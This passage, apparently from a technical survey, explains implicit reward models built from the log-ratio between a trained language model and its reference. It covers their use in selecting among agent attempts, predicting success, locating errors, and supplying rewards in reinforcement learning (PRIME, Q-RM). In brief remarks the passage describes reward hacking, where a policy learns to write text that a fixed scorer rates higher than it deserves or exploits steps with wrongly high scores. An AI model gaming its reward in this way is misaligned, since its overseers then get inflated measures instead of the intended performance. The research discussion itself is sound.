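| Cross-entropy | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| KTO | 45.7% | 46.6% |

One baseline was a process reward model trained on the same problems with the Math-Shepherd method, which labels each step by sampling continuations and checking how many reach the right answer. It averaged 47.8% and took about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. The best ready-made reward models tested reached 49.1%. The implicit scorers thus took much less computation to develop, and the best of them was slightly more accurate.

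The last column shows that the DPO-trained scorer was right far less often than its reference. A policy that is optimal for a reward favouring correct answers must be right more often than its reference, whatever the value of β, so the scorer's log-ratios can't be the soft optimal advantages for correctness. A likely explanation is that, as already seen, DPO's loss doesn't control which responses outside the dataset become more probable.

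Selection also worked about as well when Yuan and colleagues left out the reference and used only the trained model's log-probabilities. They attribute this to a strong reference already giving good steps a high probability, so that dividing by it lowers those steps' scores. Under the exact theory, however, the summed log-ratio ranks solutions by reward, while the log-probability also favours solutions that were already likely before training. Since removing the reference made little difference, the learned log-ratios seem to be only a rough measure of reward. Selecting with the original model's log-probabilities already raised accuracy from 39.1% to 45.8%.

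### Step scores during reinforcement learning

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores as training rewards, in a method called PRIME. With a fixed scorer, the policy can learn to write text that gets higher scores than it deserves. PRIME therefore keeps updating the scorer on the policy's latest responses, using only labels for whether each response is correct. This also removes the separate reward-model training stage. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME combines the returns from the step scores with the outcome reward, and uses the other responses to the same prompt as a baseline.

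Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, the method improved results on reasoning benchmarks by an average of 15.1% over the supervised fine-tuned model. The final model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with a tenth as much training data. These comparisons measure the effect of the whole training recipe, so isolating the effect of the step scores would require running the same reinforcement learning with outcome rewards alone.

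The motivation for PURE, another method in the survey, is that summing a process reward model's scores over many steps amplifies the model's errors and lets the policy exploit steps with wrongly high scores. Exact log-ratios wouldn't have this problem in a deterministic process, where they sum to the reward minus a constant, but a learned scorer's log-ratios can have it.

### The same model with and without feedback

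*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* gets its two policies from a single model by adding to the prompt a comment on a finished attempt. The reference is therefore known exactly, but it is uncertain whether the comment shifts the probabilities in proportion to the advantages.

The researchers found the hundredfold reduction in samples, relative to averaging returns, in the key-and-door world, which is small enough for them to compute the true advantages. They built one policy from the estimated advantages and another from the true ones, and measured the KL divergence between the two. About ten attempts were enough for an accurate estimate.

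They also trained agents on BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and GPT-4o mini wrote the comments. The method needed about a tenth as many environment steps as PPO with a language model of similar size, and less than a fiftieth as many as PPO with a small network trained from scratch. A second stage of training used the environment's real rewards as advantages, so the agents' final success rates don't come from log-ratios alone.

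In a test with simple comments on whether each action had been right, the agent still learned when 30% of the comments were wrong. The method's main restriction is that it has to list every possible action to find each state's missing constant, which is easy with a few possible moves but not with free text.

### Choosing among eight attempts

Oh and colleagues score agents' steps without training a scorer. They pair each publicly released model with an earlier checkpoint and use the log-ratios as scores, which they call progress advantage. They don't need to know β, since it doesn't affect rankings.

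In the main experiment, Gemma4-4B and Qwen3.5-9B each made eight attempts at every task in four benchmarks, and log-ratios were used to select one of the eight. BFCL tests sequences of tool calls, WebShop simulates online shopping, AgentDojo covers office and travel tasks, and τ²-bench Airline simulates customer service. For the deterministic attempt in the table, the model always takes the most probable token. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent for Gemma4-4B, then Qwen3.5-9B.

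| Benchmark | Average attempt | Selected attempt | One deterministic attempt | At least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 17.5, 38.5 | 19.0, 42.5 | 19.0, 42.5 | 22.0, 48.0 |
| WebShop | 41.6, 26.4 | 45.0, 42.0 | 32.0, 21.0 | 53.0, 49.0 |
| AgentDojo | 38.8, 89.0 | 43.3, 91.8 | 48.5, 94.8 | 48.5, 94.8 |
| τ²-bench Airline | 34.5, 64.8 | 48.0, 72.0 | 34.0, 60.0 | 58.0, 78.0 |
| Average | 33.1, 54.7 | 38.8, 62.1 | 33.4, 54.6 | 45.4, 67.5 |

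The last column shows the averages that perfect selection would have reached. The log-ratios closed 46% of the gap between the average attempt and perfect selection for Gemma and 58% for Qwen. The best competing score for Gemma came from a 14-billion-parameter process reward model and averaged 33.6%. For Qwen, it was a measure of the model's own confidence, which averaged 55.8%.

The gains depend on the task. One deterministic attempt matched selection among eight on BFCL and beat it on AgentDojo, using about an eighth of the compute. Selection helped on WebShop and τ²-bench Airline, where varied attempts found solutions that the deterministic one missed.

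These results are also somewhat optimistic because Oh and colleagues reported, for each model and benchmark, the best of 25 ways of combining the token scores. They tried five ways of combining token scores into a step score and five ways of combining step scores into a score for the attempt, such as taking the mean, the minimum or the last value. Even if all 25 combinations were useless and independent, the best would on average score about two standard deviations above chance. The real combinations are correlated, so the bias is probably smaller, but it could still be several points on a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

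They checked this by using one combination throughout. The log-ratio's average rank among eight scoring methods worsened from 1.50 to 2.44, but was still the best. However, they chose that combination for its results on the same benchmarks, and the combination given in the paper's text differs from the one in its table. A cleaner test would be to choose the combination on some benchmarks and evaluate it on others.

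### Predicting success and locating mistakes

Log-ratios can also be used to flag attempts that have probably failed. Oh and colleagues tested this on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, and compared the scores with the judgement of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a proprietary model that read each transcript. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

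| Agent | Airline: log-ratio, Sonnet 4.6 | Retail: log-ratio, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 0.865, 0.615 | 0.690, 0.852 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.720, 0.726 | 0.678, 0.899 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.739, 0.519 | 0.715, 0.864 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.799, 0.715 | 0.664, 0.656 |

The log-ratio did better on most of the airline tasks, but Sonnet was clearly better for three of the four agents on retail. Successful airline attempts had higher scores than failed ones from the start, while in retail the scores diverged only near the end, where a single tool call often determines the outcome. These results again use the best combination for each setting. With one fixed combination, the log-ratio's average rank was 3.75, behind Sonnet at 2.00 and slightly ahead of the 14-billion-parameter process reward model at 4.12.

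The airline results are also imprecise. Qwen3-14B succeeded at only six of the 50 tasks (12%), and the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from 0.44 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues do not claim a statistically significant improvement in general.

A pair of models can also score another model's attempts, because the optimal advantage of an action doesn't depend on which model took it. The Gemma pair reached 0.754 on the airline attempts of Qwen3.5-9B and 0.727 on those of Qwen3-14B, about the same as those models' own pairs. Some methods already steer a large model by multiplying its token probabilities by a power of a small pair's probability ratio. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as adding the small pair's advantages to the large model's log-probabilities.

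Oh and colleagues tested whether the scores could locate mistakes in 184 failed attempts by teams of agents, in which annotators had marked the decisive error. They chose the step with the lowest score as the predicted error. An advantage suits this task in principle because it leaves out bad luck in the environment. Accuracy was low for every method, but on one of the dataset's two parts the log-ratio was nearly as accurate as AgenTracer, a model trained on 2,500 failures with labelled steps.

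### What the second model contributes

If log-ratios work because of the identity, they should do better than either model's log-probabilities alone. Oh and colleagues compared how well the three predict success, averaging over the eight combinations of model and domain. The log-ratio scored 0.732, the trained model 0.679 and the reference 0.695. Each figure comes from the way of combining tokens and steps that worked best for that score, so all three are somewhat inflated.

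Comparing the two models therefore helps, though either one alone seems to contain much of the information. The reference alone did slightly better than the trained model alone, even though only the trained model has learned from rewards.

An example from the airline tasks suggests that log-ratios can favour correct steps that log-probabilities alone would score low. The agent correctly looked up a reservation with tool calls and refused to cancel it. The trained model gave the tool calls low log-probabilities, probably because such strings are rarer than ordinary language. The reference gave them even lower ones, so their log-ratios were positive.

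In another test, Oh and colleagues replaced the log-probability of the chosen token with an average over the most probable tokens at each position. The average success rate when selecting among eight attempts fell to 34.1% for Gemma and 58.1% for Qwen. This drop would be expected if the score measures the chosen action rather than the model's general confidence.

### Two games with a known reference

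Most of the experiments used whatever earlier checkpoint was public as the reference. To see how much this matters, Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two puzzle games themselves, so they knew the true reference. Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, is deterministic. In their version of FrozenLake, in which the player crosses ice, a move goes as intended 80% of the time. For each of 64 new starting positions, the trained model made 128 attempts, and they used the log-ratios to select one.

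In Sokoban, choosing attempts by their log-ratios against the true reference gave a successful attempt every time. When the base model Qwen2.5-3B replaced the true reference, selection beat a random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. Using the average of the base and final models' parameters as the reference recovered about 60% of the lost performance. The wrong reference can therefore make selection much worse, even if it is closely related to the right one.

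In FrozenLake, all three references gave similar improvements, and all fell well short of perfect selection. The theory predicts a shortfall when transitions are random, because the outcome depends partly on slips, which the actions' log-ratios don't include.

The Sokoban result is the clearest support for using log-ratios to score single steps, but it tests only the choice between whole attempts. A scorer can rank attempts perfectly and still credit the wrong moves. In games this small, researchers could compute the exact soft optimal advantages and compare them with the log-ratios move by move. Oh and colleagues leave to future work controlled tests of how closely the scores approximate the advantage.

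### How far released models meet the premises

Oh and colleagues assume that public models are close to the optimum of their training objective. They concede that this is barely falsifiable, since developers rarely publish full training details. In effect, they defend the assumption by showing that the scores are useful across several models and tasks. Using the scores to rank attempts also requires less accuracy than using them to measure advantages. A policy partway to the optimum could have log-ratios that are much too small but in nearly the right order. However, good rankings don't show that the identity explains them, since log-probabilities from a single model also predict success to some extent.

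The choice of reference is a more specific problem. The reference was a DPO checkpoint from late in training for Olmo3, but the base model for the Gemma and Qwen models. If a developer fine-tuned the base model on example responses before reinforcement learning, the log-ratios also include the effects of that fine-tuning. A token may then score well because it fits the format of a chat assistant. Such a score could still help predict success, since badly formatted tool calls fail, but it would not be an advantage under the training reward.

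Even with the right reference, the training reward may have little to do with the agent's current task. Oh and colleagues tested whether training on the task itself helps, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 WebShop tasks. Selecting attempts by its log-ratios against the base model gave a 35% success rate, compared with 31% for the average attempt. They then trained the model on WebShop with GRPO and a KL penalty. Selecting from the same attempts by the log-ratios between the models after and before this training raised the success rate to 38%. The theory predicts an improvement, but this one amounts to only three tasks.

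Training with clipping instead of a KL penalty does not necessarily keep a model close to the reference. PPO and similar methods limit only the distance from the policy that generated the latest batch, so the total distance from the original model can become much larger. Oh and colleagues include models trained this way by assuming that clipping keeps every probability close to its value under the reference. With a clipping limit of ε = 0.2, that assumption implies that no token has a log-ratio above 0.18, which is easy to check for any pair of models. The log-ratios may still be useful when the assumption fails, but they then roughly combine the advantages of many successive policies instead of equalling the soft optimal advantage.

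### Line breaks and key numbers

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, examined a DPO model's log-ratios on a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. This example is less favourable to token scores than the Reddit summary, because in both solutions line breaks received high scores while the numbers that determined the answer received little weight.

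They give two reasons. A model that generates text must assign high probabilities to whatever usually comes next, even if it doesn't deserve a high reward. And dividing by a reference model's probability can produce extreme scores.

The identity explains part of this pattern. A token to which the reference policy already gives a probability near 1 can have at most a tiny advantage, so a low score for a correct number is not necessarily an error. The rest of the pattern does count against the DPO scores, because a wrong number that ruins the solution should have a strongly negative score and a line break should rarely matter much.

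Chen and colleagues propose a separate scoring model, Q-RM, which does not have to generate text. It assigns a raw score, or logit, to each token in its context. They train it on preferences so that the average logit of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by a margin. The derivation starts from the maximum-entropy identity but drops the term that normalises the probabilities, on the assumption that the optimal policy is almost deterministic. Without that term, the identity does not fix the overall level of the scores in each state, so interpreting them as optimal action values depends on the policy being almost deterministic.

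Q-RM worked well as a source of training rewards. Under PPO, average single-attempt accuracy on mathematics was 5.85 percentage points higher than with an outcome reward model and 4.56 points higher than with a token-level process reward model. Under REINFORCE, the gains were 4.70 and 5.73 points, respectively. Training with Q-RM on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, converged 12 times faster than with the outcome model.

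The main benefit of log-ratios is that they take almost no extra work to compute once the models exist. Q-RM loses this benefit because it needs preference data and another large model. One configuration used a 70-billion-parameter scorer to train a 3-billion-parameter policy.

### Scores for unfamiliar text

An explicit reward model usually computes its score with one extra layer on top of the network's internal representation of the response. If two wordings of an answer have similar representations, they get similar scores. An implicit reward model computes its score from the probabilities of the response's individual tokens. Raising the probability of "The answer is 12" may not raise the probability of "We get twelve", so what the model learns from one wording may not carry over to the other. Implicit reward models may therefore generalise less well, especially to text that differs from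 their training data in wording rather than quality.

The experiments above don't show how large this gap is. In the agent tests, the explicit reward models did worse than log-ratios, but most of them were trained on mathematics or ordinary conversations instead of agent tasks. A fair comparison would start both kinds of scorer from the same model, train them on the same data, and test them on reworded responses.

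Training also depends on more than how accurately the scores rank responses. Chen and colleagues report that an outcome reward model could rank responses more accurately than Q-RM and still produce a weaker policy, because it gave no information about individual tokens.
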